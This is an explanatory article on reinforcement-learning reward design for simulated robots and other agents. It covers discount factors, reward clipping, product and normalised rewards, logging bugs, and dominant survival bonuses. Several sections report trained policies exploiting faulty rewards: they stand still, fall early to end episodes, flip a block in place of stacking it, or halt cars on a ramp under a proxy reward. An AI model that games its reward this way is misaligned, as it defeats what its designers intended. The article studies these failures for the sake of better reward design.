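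Discounting also changes the balance between components that arrive at different times. Suppose leaning forward earns an extra 0.08 per step for 100 steps and then causes a penalty of 10. Without discounting, the robot gains 8 and loses 10, so it should not lean. With γ at 0.99, the gain is worth 5.07 and the penalty 3.66, so leaning becomes the better choice.

The same discount factor can also cover different lengths of time. A hundred steps last 5 seconds for the Half Cheetah and 1.5 seconds for the Humanoid. A penalty 5 seconds away therefore keeps 37% of its size for the Half Cheetah and only 3.5% for the Humanoid.

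Asai and colleagues adjust the discount factor to the control rate, using γ = 1 − 0.5 / (decisions per second). This gives 0.975 at 20 decisions per second and 0.833 at 3. A reward one second away counts for nearly the same fraction of its size at both rates, 0.60 and 0.58. If they had kept 0.975 at the slower rate, the same reward would have counted for 0.93 of its size.

### Clipping the total at zero

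Some legged-robot code replaces any negative total reward with zero. The widely copied library legged_gym includes this as an option to stop the learner from ending episodes early to escape negative rewards. But it also hides some differences between the components, because every step with a negative total receives the same reward, however negative the total was.

| Tracking reward | Penalties | Sum | Reward after clipping |
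| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.1 |

Penalties of 0.8 and 2.0 give the same immediate reward in the first two rows, and better tracking doesn't increase it in the third. While the sum stays below zero, no component affects the immediate reward, whatever its weight. The learner can still choose between these actions based on what they lead to later.

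Clipping each step's total reward at zero can reverse the ranking of two gaits. Suppose a jerky gait's total reward alternates between +1 and −1, while a smooth gait earns 0.3 at every step. Before clipping, the smooth gait has the higher average, 0.3 compared with 0. After clipping, the jerky gait's average rises to 0.5 and it ranks higher, because its penalties count only up to the point where they cancel that step's positive rewards.

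A component log may not show the effect of clipping if the program records the components before it clips their sum. A designer would then see a steady penalty of 2.0 and might assume the learner was trying to reduce it. Comparing the sum of the logged components with the reward the learner received reveals the difference.

### Products instead of sums

Some rewards multiply their components. Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, a set of 27 simulated tasks for humanoid robots, define the walking reward as

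R = standing × effort × speed

where each factor is at most 1, and the effort factor is higher when the robot uses less effort. No factor has a written weight. Instead, the effective weight of each factor is the product of the others.

| Situation | Standing | Effort | Speed | Reward | Gain from raising speed by 0.1 | Gain from raising standing by 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
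| Upright and moving | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.081 | 0.045 |
| Badly bent and moving | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.045 |
| Upright and nearly still | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.081 | 0.001 |

Extra speed earns a ninth as much when the robot is badly bent as when it is upright, and better posture earns almost nothing when the robot is nearly still. Multiplying the factors prevents the robot from making up for a terrible posture with speed, which it could do under a weighted sum. But if one factor is close to zero, the learner gets very little reward for improving the others.

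Designers can limit this effect by restricting a factor's range. Sferrazza and colleagues keep the effort factor between 0.8 and 1, so effort can reduce the reward by at most a fifth.

In another of their tasks, the robot walks through a dense group of poles. The reward is the average of a stability score and a speed score, and the code multiplies it by 0.1 whenever the robot touches a pole. A robot that would otherwise earn 0.9 loses 0.81 at that step, while one that would earn 0.2 loses 0.18. A poor walker, which probably hits more poles, therefore loses less reward per collision.

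Their reaching task uses a sum instead. The robot earns up to 5 for keeping its pelvis upright, another 5 if its hand is within a metre of the target, and 10 more if the hand is within 5 cm. Even if the hand never gets close, the robot still earns the reward for staying upright.

The walking humanoid in the DeepMind Control Suite, another standard set of simulated tasks, also has a product reward, which Liang and colleagues describe as running speed multiplied by two factors, one for the size of the controls and one for how upright the body is. They leave it out of their comparison of weights because its structure is so different.

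Multiplying reward factors also makes them harder to track. The values of the separate factors don't add up to the value of the whole reward, so a method like SAC-D can't treat them as components. The product of their averages can also differ from the average reward. If a robot stands perfectly still for half an episode and slides along the floor at full speed for the other half, the standing and speed factors may both average 0.5. Multiplying these averages gives about 0.25, but the actual reward is zero at every step.

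### Entropy bonuses and normalisation

Multiplying all weights by the same number keeps the ranking of policies, but it can still change what a learner does if the algorithm adds something of its own to the reward. With SAC's entropy bonus, for example, the ideal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(s, a) / α)

where α sets the size of the bonus. Dividing every reward weight by 100 therefore has the same effect on this policy as multiplying α by 100.

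Suppose the weighted value of a torque a is 10(a − a\*)² lower than that of the best torque a\*. With α = 0.2, the policy's torques have a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing all the weights by 100 raises the standard deviation to 1, even though the ratios between the components stay the same. The Humanoid's torques can only vary between −0.4 and 0.4, so its policy would be almost completely random. Many versions of SAC adjust α automatically to keep randomness near a chosen level, which largely cancels this effect.

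Other algorithms normalise the values they learn from. Liang and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as do Zhu and colleagues. PPO updates the policy using each action's advantage, which is how much better the action scored than the average for the same situation. Liang and colleagues rescale these advantages to a common mean and standard deviation across all the graphics processors they train on. If the designer doubles every weight, the standard deviation doubles too, so the rescaled advantages stay the same.

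However, a rare event can change how much everything else in the batch counts. Suppose 1,000 advantages have a standard deviation of 1, and a fall changes one of them to −100. The standard deviation rises to about 3.3. After dividing by it, an ordinary difference in speed counts for only 30% as much as it would in a batch without a fall.

Clipping after normalisation can also shrink a large penalty. Stable-Baselines3, the library that Asai and colleagues use, has an optional tool that divides rewards by a running standard deviation of the return. By default, it then clips the result to between −10 and 10. If the standard deviation is 20, a fall penalty of 1,000 becomes 50 after division and 10 after clipping. The learner would receive the same penalty if the designer had written 200.

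These methods normalise the total reward. Some programs normalise each component separately, as some language-model training does within groups of answers, and this changes the components' relative weights. If speed has a standard deviation of 1 and the contact cost has a standard deviation of 0.001, separate normalisation gives them equal spreads, which multiplies the contact cost's weight relative to speed by 1,000.

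### Components that are silently zero

A component may also have no effect because its input is broken. In the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a user noticed that 84 of the 111 numbers describing the four-legged Ant's state were always zero. These were the contact forces, which should not all be zero while the robot stands on the ground. Another user found the same problem in the Humanoid with MuJoCo 2.0 and pointed out that the reward therefore depended on the simulator version.

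When these forces are zero, the contact cost is zero whatever its weight. The Farama Foundation says users reported the fault in Humanoid versions 3 and earlier when they ran them with newer versions of the software that connects them to MuJoCo. Version 4 had the bug mentioned earlier, and version 5 restored the contact cost with version 3's default weight. The Farama Foundation recommends version 5 but still maintains version 4 so researchers can reproduce earlier results.

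The missing cost is probably small for a gentle walk. In the earlier example, it was 0.1 out of a total of about 6. But its cap may be as high as 10 per step, twice the survival bonus, so a policy that lands very hard might earn much more reward without it.

One participant in the GitHub discussion asked whether people could still trust published results from these environments. Another replied that comparing results across MuJoCo versions was pointless, but that comparing methods in the same environment was still valid. This seems right, although a method that outperforms others without contact costs might not do so with them. The fault also removed contact forces from the robot's observations, so the missing penalty may not explain the whole difference in results between versions.

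A log can misreport a reward component even when the reward itself is computed correctly. The Farama Foundation reports in its notes on version 5 that the logged control cost sometimes contained the contact cost instead, and sometimes left out the weight. For the Humanoid walking at 1 m/s in the earlier example, an unweighted log would show a control cost of 0.68 instead of 0.068, making effort look ten times as important as it was.

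A designer can catch this error by adding up the logged components and comparing the sum with the reward the learner received. In the example, the sum is 5.47 and the reward is 6.08. This check would not catch the missing contact cost, because that cost is zero in both the log and the reward. To catch it, the designer has to test separately that each component changes when it should, for instance by dropping the robot from a small height and seeing whether the contact cost rises.

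### Estimating effective weights from logs

Suppose that four Humanoid policies all stay upright for 1,000 steps and earn the following undiscounted returns. The table leaves out the contact cost.

| Component | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survival bonus | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Forward speed | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,300 | 224 |
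| Control cost | −50 | −80 | −120 | −150 | −100 | 38 |
| **Total** | **5,950** | **6,120** | **6,280** | **6,450** | **6,200** | **186** |

The standard deviation of each component's contribution is a more useful estimate of its effective weight than the average. It shows that speed affects the ranking about six times as much as the control cost. The average is easier to calculate, but it makes the survival bonus look by far the most important, even though the bonus doesn't distinguish between these policies at all.

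But the standard deviation depends on which policies are in the log. If one of them had fallen after 200 steps, the survival bonus would have had the largest spread. A penalty can also have no spread because it is working. Once every policy has learned to avoid falling, a fall penalty is zero in every episode, but removing it might bring the falls back. Some of the spread may also come from things the robot can't control, such as random bumps in the ground.

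Statisticians have studied a similar problem in composite indices, which combine several indicators into one score. In *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) distinguish an indicator's stated weight from its actual importance, which they measure as the expected share of the final score's variance that would disappear if the indicator were held constant. In six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, they found that the importance of some indicators differed greatly from what their weights suggested. Because the indicators were correlated, choosing other weights often could not fix the mismatch.

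Correlated components are also a problem for this measure when the aim is to understand a reward. In the table, faster policies use more effort, so speed and control cost rise together. If we estimate importance with the squared correlation between each component and the total, both get more than 0.99. The control cost looks as important as speed, but the policies with the highest control costs have the highest totals, because their extra speed adds more reward than the extra effort takes away. To separate the two, the designer would need policies that walk at the same speed with different amounts of effort.

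Logs of whole episodes also leave out discounting. A designer can calculate discounted returns from the rewards at each step, but the result depends on the starting step. A fall at step 900 hardly affects the discounted return from the start of the episode, but it may determine what the robot does at step 890. The component values and influence measures described earlier apply to individual steps, though they rely on the critic's predictions.

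Calculating the components for a behaviour the designer doesn't want can be more informative. In a GitHub discussion of a reward for walking, a user printed the components and found that an agent could earn 47 by taking a single long footstep, while effort and velocity penalties subtracted only about 10. The agent could therefore get almost all of the available reward without leaving its starting position, and the user suggested changing at least the weights. This test needs no trained critic, but it covers only the bad behaviours that somebody has thought of.

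The most direct way to estimate a component's effective weight is to change its written weight slightly, train several new policies and measure how their behaviour changes. This includes the effects of clipping, discounting and normalisation. It requires many training runs, because policies trained with the same weights can differ by chance. The result may not hold for larger changes, since the best behaviour can switch suddenly, as in the earlier example with three policies.

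## How does one dominant component shape learned movement?

A component is dominant when its effective weight is so large that the other components barely affect behaviour. The survival bonus is the best-studied example, because several groups have changed its size or removed it and reported how the trained bodies moved.

### Why standing still pays so well

If we ignore the control and contact costs, the Humanoid earns 5 per step for standing still, or 5,000 over a full 1,000-step episode. Walking at 1 m/s earns 6.25 per step, so a walker has to stay up for 800 steps, or 12 seconds, to earn the same 5,000. A walker that never falls earns 6,250, so standing still is not the best policy under this reward, but it is much easier to find.

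The break-even point depends on the size of the bonus. The last column of the table assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit.

| Survival bonus | Return for standing 1,000 steps | Reward per step at 1 m/s | Steps the walker must last | Steps with discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5,000 | 6.25 | 800 | about 160 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3.25 | about 615 | about 95 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.25 | about 444 | about 58 |

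Discounting lowers the threshold because the rewards that a standing body would collect much later add little to its total. With a bonus of 5 per step, standing forever has a discounted value of 500. A walker earning 6.25 per step passes that total after about 160 steps, or 2.4 seconds.

The discounted figures are often more relevant. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) got better results on simulated walking tasks when the critic kept predicting future reward beyond the time limit than when it treated the limit like a fall. But the discounted figures also assume that the walker always falls at the same step. If it has a constant small chance of falling at each step, it needs to last nearly 400 steps on average, because discounting limits how much an unusually long walk can make up for an early fall.

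An untrained policy is far from all of these thresholds. Suppose it falls after 20 steps whatever it tries. Staying up for one more step adds 5, while moving 0.1 m/s faster for all 20 steps adds only 2.5, so the early updates mostly improve balance. Once the body can stand for a whole episode, it earns 5,000 by doing so. If it instead walks at 1 m/s and falls at step 100, it earns only 625, and the next update pushes the policy back towards standing.

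The total return would look healthy as it climbed from about 100 to 5,000. Liang and colleagues note that researchers commonly consider this task solved at 6,000, so a motionless body would earn five sixths of that score. Logging the components separately would show 5,000 for survival and 0 for forward speed.

A survival bonus also works like a penalty for falling. If the body falls after T steps, a bonus of b per step adds up to

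b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b / (1 − γ) − γᵀ × b / (1 − γ)

The first part is the same for every policy. The second is a single penalty of b / (1 − γ), discounted to the moment of the fall. Without a time limit, a bonus of 5 at γ = 0.99 therefore produces the same ranking of policies as a fall penalty of 500. The bonus creates the same kind of problem as the Bipedal Walker's falling penalty, even though the designer wrote it as a small positive number.

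### Changing the bonus and retraining

Reda and colleagues tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on Walker2D, a two-legged body in the PyBullet simulator. They used TD3, an actor-critic method, and averaged ten runs for each setting. They scored every policy without the bonus, so a larger bonus could not raise the score by itself.

The default bonus of 1 did significantly better than bonuses of 0 or 5. With no bonus, the learner struggled to discover a basic walk and ended up falling forward. With a bonus of 5, the character balanced but never stepped forward. At γ = 0.99, bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 correspond to fall penalties of 0, 100 and 500.

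If the motionless walker balanced for 1,000 steps, its training return would have been about 5,000 before penalties. The same paper reports an average of 2,459 for trained walkers in the default environment, so a designer who compared the two totals would have chosen the motionless one. Tracking the components separately would have shown that walkers earned almost no forward reward with the bonus of 5, and only a short burst of it before each fall with no bonus.

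A bonus can also become dominant without getting larger. In another experiment, Reda and colleagues had the policy choose target joint angles, which a simple controller converted into torques. Standing became much easier to learn, because a policy can hold a pose by repeating the same targets. Training got stuck in a standing posture more often than with direct torques, and the problem was worst in Walker2D. To fix this, the researchers kept the bonus the same but started Walker2D from a wider range of poses for the first 180,000 interactions before returning to the normal starting pose.

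Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, subtracted the survival bonus of 5 from each step's reward while training the Humanoid. Their method makes random changes to a simple policy and moves the policy towards the changes that score higher. It learns only from episode totals, which don't distinguish a change that made the body faster from one that just kept it up longer.

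Falls strongly affected those totals. Mania and colleagues saw the returns spread out more as training progressed, because a small change to a good policy could make the body fall early. They divided each update by the standard deviation of the returns. They say that without this division, the updates at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start.

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, also subtracted 5 per step on the Humanoid, after finding that the bonus led to policies that stood on the same spot until the episode ended. Their method uses only the ranking of the returns. The size of the bonus therefore can't inflate an update, but it can still put the policies in the wrong order:

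| Policy | Return with the bonus | Return without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stands for 1,000 steps | 5,000 | 0 |
| Walks at 1 m/s, falls after 700 steps | 4,375 | 875 |

Teoh and colleagues made a smaller change. They cut the Humanoid's bonus from 5 to 2 because it was much larger than the other objectives, and found that SAC's convergence on the original task stayed the same. The bonus was therefore probably not dominant for that learner, despite its size. (The formula they print also has a control-cost weight of 0.001, a hundredth of Gymnasium's default, so the bonus may not be the only thing they changed in their version of the task.)

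Removing the bonus ruined one walker but helped train another. The bodies, simulators and learners all differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Part of the explanation is probably that a fall also ends the forward reward, which gives a policy an incentive to stay up even without a bonus. That incentive is weak until the policy can walk, because it earns very little forward reward before then.

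### One running task in three simulators

The simulator comparison by Liang and colleagues also shows how much the bonus for a running humanoid varies. The table gives MuJoCo's speed weight per m/s, after the conversion explained earlier. Liang and colleagues used Flex, Nvidia's physics engine, for their own version.

| Component | MuJoCo | Roboschool | Flex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survival bonus | 5 | 2 | 2 |
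| Forward speed | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Facing the target | none | none | 0.5 |
| Upright torso | none | none | 0.05 |
| Control cost | −0.1 | −0.1 / number of controls | −0.5 |
| Electricity or torque | none | −4.25 | −4 / maximum torque |
| Each joint at its limit | none | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Foot contact | none | −1 | −1 |
| External forces | −0.000005 | none | none |
| **Speed that earns as much as the bonus** | **4 m/s** | **2 m/s** | **2 m/s** |

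Relative to speed, the bonus is half as large in Roboschool and Flex as in MuJoCo. The penalties may matter even more. According to Liang and colleagues, the foot term in Flex subtracts 1 for each foot touching the ground. A body standing on both feet and facing its target would earn 2 + 0.5 + 0.05 − 2 = 0.55 per step before effort penalties, or 550 over 1,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for the same behaviour in MuJoCo.

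Penalising a walking robot for touching the ground would be odd, so the description may be imprecise. If the penalty covers only other collisions, a standing robot could earn up to 2,550 in Flex, still about half the MuJoCo figure.

Total returns are therefore hard to compare between simulators. Liang and colleagues report that a return of 3,000 in Flex corresponds to a speed of about 2 m/s, and 5,000 to about 4 m/s. In MuJoCo, a humanoid can earn 5,000 while standing still. The penalties also differ in size. At 2 m/s, the positive components in Flex add up to 4,550 over an episode, so the penalties must subtract roughly 1,550, while the MuJoCo Humanoid's control cost can subtract at most 272.

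Liang and colleagues say they chose a smaller bonus and added terms because this led to more natural and symmetric running. They don't separate the effect of the smaller bonus from that of the added terms, so the bonus may explain only part of the improvement.

### When ending the episode early pays

If each step instead gives a reward of −c, then by the same formula, ending the episode is worth c / (1 − γ), because the agent avoids all later losses.

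A fall penalty can offset the incentive to fall early, but only if it is large enough. The Unitree G1's fall penalty comes to 4 at 50 decisions per second. With γ at 0.99, it offsets an average loss of only 0.04 per step. If an untrained robot loses 0.1 per step on everything else, its discounted return is −4 if it falls immediately and −10 if it stays up indefinitely. legged_gym's clipping option is meant to remove this incentive.

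Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe the problem in imitation learning, where nobody writes a survival bonus or a step cost at all. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the learner's. Let D be its estimate, between 0 and 1, that an action came from the expert. The learner's reward rises with D, and researchers have used several formulas for it:

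| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas reward better imitation, but the first is always positive and the second is always negative. Because the code usually assigns zero reward after an episode ends, the first formula includes a hidden survival bonus and the second a hidden penalty for every step.

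Under the second formula with γ = 0.99, a beginner with D = 0.1 gets a discounted return of −230 if it stays up indefinitely and −22 if it falls after 10 steps. Even if it improves to D = 0.5, staying up indefinitely gives −69, which is still worse than the beginner's early fall.

The third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but it has a similar problem at the start of training. The discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy, so the rewards are mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues say that learners commonly end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

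The always-positive formula causes the opposite failure. In their example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the episode. Another policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and only then to the goal. An ideal discriminator comparing these two policies gives D = 0.5 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for moving to the goal, and 0 for going back. The rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the two returns are:

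expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The detour earns more because the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. The discriminator correctly classifies going back as a move the expert never makes, but the lowest reward it can assign to that move is zero.

A positive reward can also make an imitation method look better than it is. On a walking task, such a reward always encourages the body to avoid falling, however well the discriminator judges the movement. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the learner can often solve such tasks with any strictly positive reward, so a good walk is weak evidence that the discriminator has learned the expert's behavior.

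One remedy is to have the discriminator score the end of the episode too. This method adds a number to the observation to mark whether the episode has ended, and learns a reward for the state after the end instead of fixing it at zero. If the expert never falls, the learner gets a low reward after a fall, so it can no longer avoid low rewards by falling.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this doesn't handle tasks with several possible endings. An arm might end an episode by completing its task or dropping the object. If most of the expected reward comes from having reached an ending, the learner may not distinguish well between these endings. The paper also reports that its own version of the remedy needed more data than the standard method.

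A designer who watched only the total return might mistake quick falls for progress. Without discounting, shortening an episode from 1,000 steps to 10 at −2.3 per step raises the return from −2,300 to −23. Logging the reward components separately adds nothing here because only one is written. The designer would have to plot the average reward per step next to the episode length to see that the reward stayed at −2.3 while the episodes got shorter.

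### A humanoid that stopped at obstacles

Current robot rewards can encourage standing still even without a survival bonus. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90 cm humanoid to cross stepping stones, narrow beams and other difficult terrain at a commanded speed. On the hardest terrain, policies trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. The robot never crossed the obstacle when trained with the usual exponential reward for following the commanded speed.

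Suppose a robot is commanded to walk straight ahead, and the reward weights give it up to 2 for matching the commanded speed, up to 2 for matching the commanded turning rate, and up to 1.1 for staying upright. If it stops and stands straight, it still gets the full reward for the last two, because the commanded turning rate is zero. It therefore earns at least 3.1 of the available 5.1, ignoring penalties, so in practice the turning and posture rewards act as a survival bonus of 3.1.

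By the earlier calculation, a robot that keeps walking at exactly the commanded speed must stay up for about 61% of the remaining time to earn as much reward as one that stops. That is difficult on stepping stones early in training.

Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 1.5 for any forward speed between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. This raises the reward for continuing to walk to 6.6 and lowers the threshold to 47%. The robot also receives the full bonus when it slows down to place its feet, whereas the exponential reward falls quickly as the robot slows. They note that designers often reward progress towards a position instead, but their own robot could not track its position.

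They also gave the robot time to recover before an episode ends. When it tilts more than 63 degrees, the episode has only a 1% chance of ending at each step, which leaves about two seconds on average. They did this so the policy could practise regaining its balance, but it also means that a stumble loses less reward.

The finished policy crossed stepping stones and a balance beam in nearly all of 500 simulated trials. The published ablations remove other parts of the system, such as its memory and final training stage, so they don't measure how much the new bonus helped.

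The total return would not have shown this failure clearly, because a halted robot still gets three fifths of the maximum and the average over all terrains would also include robots walking well on flat ground. A component log would show the speed reward near zero and the turning and posture rewards near their maximums, but only if the designer logged each terrain separately.

### Effort costs and the choice of gait

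A penalty can also dominate. With a control-cost weight above about 2.35, walking at 1 m/s gave the Humanoid less total reward than standing still. A smaller effort penalty can be useful because it helps select a gait.

Suppose a four-legged robot receives a reward of 10 for each metre it travels. It can bound, using 50 units of energy per metre, or trot, using 12, and it uses no energy when standing still. The table shows the reward per metre.

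| Energy weight | Bounding | Trotting | Standing still | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Bounding or trotting |
| 0.1 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | Trotting |
| 0.5 | −15 | 4 | 0 | Trotting |
| 1 | −40 | −2 | 0 | Standing still |

Any positive weight on the energy penalty gives trotting a higher reward than bounding. The size of the weight matters only when the robot can save energy by doing less of the task, in this case by stopping.

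At a weight of 0.5, trotting earns the most reward, but a robot that has so far discovered only bounding would earn more by standing still. A weight that suits the final gait can therefore prevent the robot from ever finding it. This is a good reason to raise effort penalties gradually, as Zhu and colleagues did.

Experiments support the idea that an energy penalty can be useful. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) compared the energy that a simulated A1, a small four-legged robot, needed to travel one metre at different speeds using three hand-programmed gaits: a walk, a trot and a bounce, which is a modified gallop. Walking was the most efficient at low speeds, trotting at intermediate speeds and bouncing at high speeds, which resembles the pattern in horses.

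They then trained policies at 0.375, 0.9 and 1.5 m/s with a reward for saving energy. The policies learned the most efficient gait for each speed, although nobody had specified when each foot should touch the ground. They also used less energy than the programmed gaits. That comparison slightly favours the learned policies, since the programmed controller did not optimise the path of the swinging foot for energy.

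*LoComposition* (2026) tested a newer design with and without an energy term. Without rewards for a particular gait or for saving energy, a four-legged robot learned to cross rough terrain but used a bounding gait that took a lot of energy. Adding an energy term changed the gait to a trot and cut the cost of transport (the energy needed to move a given weight a given distance) by 76%, and the robot could still cross the terrain.

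The paper argues that the energy term selects among workable gaits without prescribing one, unlike rewards for keeping feet in the air or lifting them to a certain height. This seems right, but the designer still has to choose the term's weight. When the researchers varied that weight, they found a trade-off between efficiency and the ability to cross terrain.

The total reward can be misleading here too. In the invented example with a weight of 0.5, a robot that stops bounding and stands still raises its reward from −15 to 0. On a plot of the total, this would look like the early part of a successful change to trotting. Plotting energy and distance separately would show the difference, since energy falls in both cases but distance falls only when the robot stops.

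### A block turned upside down

An intermediate reward can dominate when it is easier to earn than the reward for the final goal. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to grasp one block and stack it on another. In the usual account of a well-known failure on this task, the arm earned reward for the height of the block's underside and learned to flip the block over, which raised the underside without grasping or stacking.

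Flipping the block worked so well because it earns the same height reward as stacking and is much easier to discover. If both blocks are 4 cm tall, stacking one on the other puts its bottom face 4 cm above the table, and turning it upside down on the table does the same.

The total reward would have risen as the arm learned to flip the block, which might have looked like progress towards stacking. Tracking the components separately would have shown a high reward for height and none for completing the stack. Measuring the height of the block's centre would distinguish flipping from stacking, because a symmetrical block's centre stays 2 cm above the table when flipped but rises to 6 cm when stacked.

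## Does a different or stronger learner change what a wrong weight does?

A robot arm may flip a block instead of stacking it because flipping earns more reward, or because stacking earns more but the arm has never discovered it. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the first requires rewriting the reward and the second requires more exploration or training.

### Unfinished learning or a wrong reward

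Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, separates the two causes on a 5 × 5 grid that is small enough for exact calculation. The goal is eight steps from the start and gives a reward of +10, and each step before it gives −0.1. Two pits, each four steps from the start, also end the episode. Their reward is normally −10, but Jueng changed it to +5 and then to +20.

If P is the pit's reward and γ is 0.95, the two routes are worth

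goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38

pit: 0.95³ × P − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857P − 0.285

Going to the pit and going to the goal are worth the same when the pit reward P is 7.774. At P = 5, going to the pit is worth only 4.0, so the best policy still walks to the goal. At P = 20, going to the pit is worth 16.86, so the best policy goes straight there.

The Q-learning agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs at both settings. At +20 it had learned the best policy for a wrong reward, but at +5 it had not finished learning. The pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn the goal's reward. Jueng admits first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking, in which a learner exploits a faulty reward.

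The threshold also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.8 it falls to about 3.8, which makes the +5 pit the best destination. So a designer can't judge this reward without knowing the learner's discount factor.

Neural networks can get stuck in the same way. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes PPO agents that received a reward for relieving simulated needs and could also reset those needs with an action that carried little penalty. In both tasks tested, the agents relieved their needs and left the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting checked. When the reset carried a modest penalty, the agents solved the task.

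*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a general condition for this kind of stall in policy-gradient learning, the family of methods that includes PPO. A bad output can stall learning if its reward is above the learner's current average but below the best available, and the learner initially produces it more often than the best output. The +5 pit is similar, since it gives more reward than aimless wandering but less than the goal.

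### Nine faulty rewards

More training or a larger network might help a policy that hasn't finished learning, but if the reward is wrong, it could make the behaviour worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this with nine deliberately faulty rewards. The paper trained each policy on a faulty reward, called the proxy reward, and scored it on the true reward, which measures what the designer wanted.

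The experiments used four environments. In the traffic simulations, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either at a motorway merge or where four lanes narrow to one. The COVID policy tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules each day for a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. The glucose policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the fourth policy plays the Atari game Riverraid.

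Pan and colleagues distinguish misweighting from two other kinds of fault. In an ontological fault, the proxy measures the wrong concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a fault of scope, it measures the right concept over too small an area or too short a time.

| Environment | Fault | Proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Sudden change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
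| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| Atari | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Wrong concept | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Wrong concept | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Wrong concept | Penalises shooting | No | No |
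| Glucose | Wrong concept | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |
| Traffic | Wrong scope | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

By this count, one of the four misweighted rewards did harm, compared with three of the four rewards that measured the wrong concept and the single reward that had the wrong scope.

Pan and colleagues' main experiment varied the number of parameters in the actor and critic networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size as the policy switched to a different behaviour, which they call a phase transition.

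In the merge simulation with average speed as the proxy, small networks let the self-driving cars join the motorway, while large ones stopped them on the ramp. For example, if letting one car merge slows all 20 cars to 20 m/s, and stopping it lets the other 19 drive at 25 m/s, then stopping it raises the average speed from 20 to 23.75 m/s but leaves its passengers stuck on the ramp.

The change in the COVID policy was less obviously bad. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included the political cost of imposing rules before people could see an outbreak.

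In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. Whether this counts as a failure depends on accepting cost as the true reward. (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reverses the roles. In that 2025 paper's version, optimising the proxy saves money at the expense of the patient's health, so its results on this task are not directly comparable.)

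Pan and colleagues also tried three other ways of strengthening the learner, each in one environment:

- **Finer actions.** In traffic, they rounded each acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
- **Better observations.** In the COVID simulation, they tested more of the population at random. The proxy reward stayed similar and the true reward fell slightly.
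- **Longer training.** In Riverraid, they trained for more steps on the reward that underweights smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell.

The last result conflicts with the table in which Pan and colleagues list this misweighting as harmless. The table probably covers only the experiments that varied network size, since they define a phase transition as a change that comes with greater model capacity. If we count the harm from longer training, two of the four misweighted rewards did damage.

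The count also depends on how we classify the faults. Ignoring political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so a designer could reasonably call that misweighting too. Since Pan and colleagues chose how wrong to make each weight, we could not infer from even a corrected count how often wrong weights do harm in practice.

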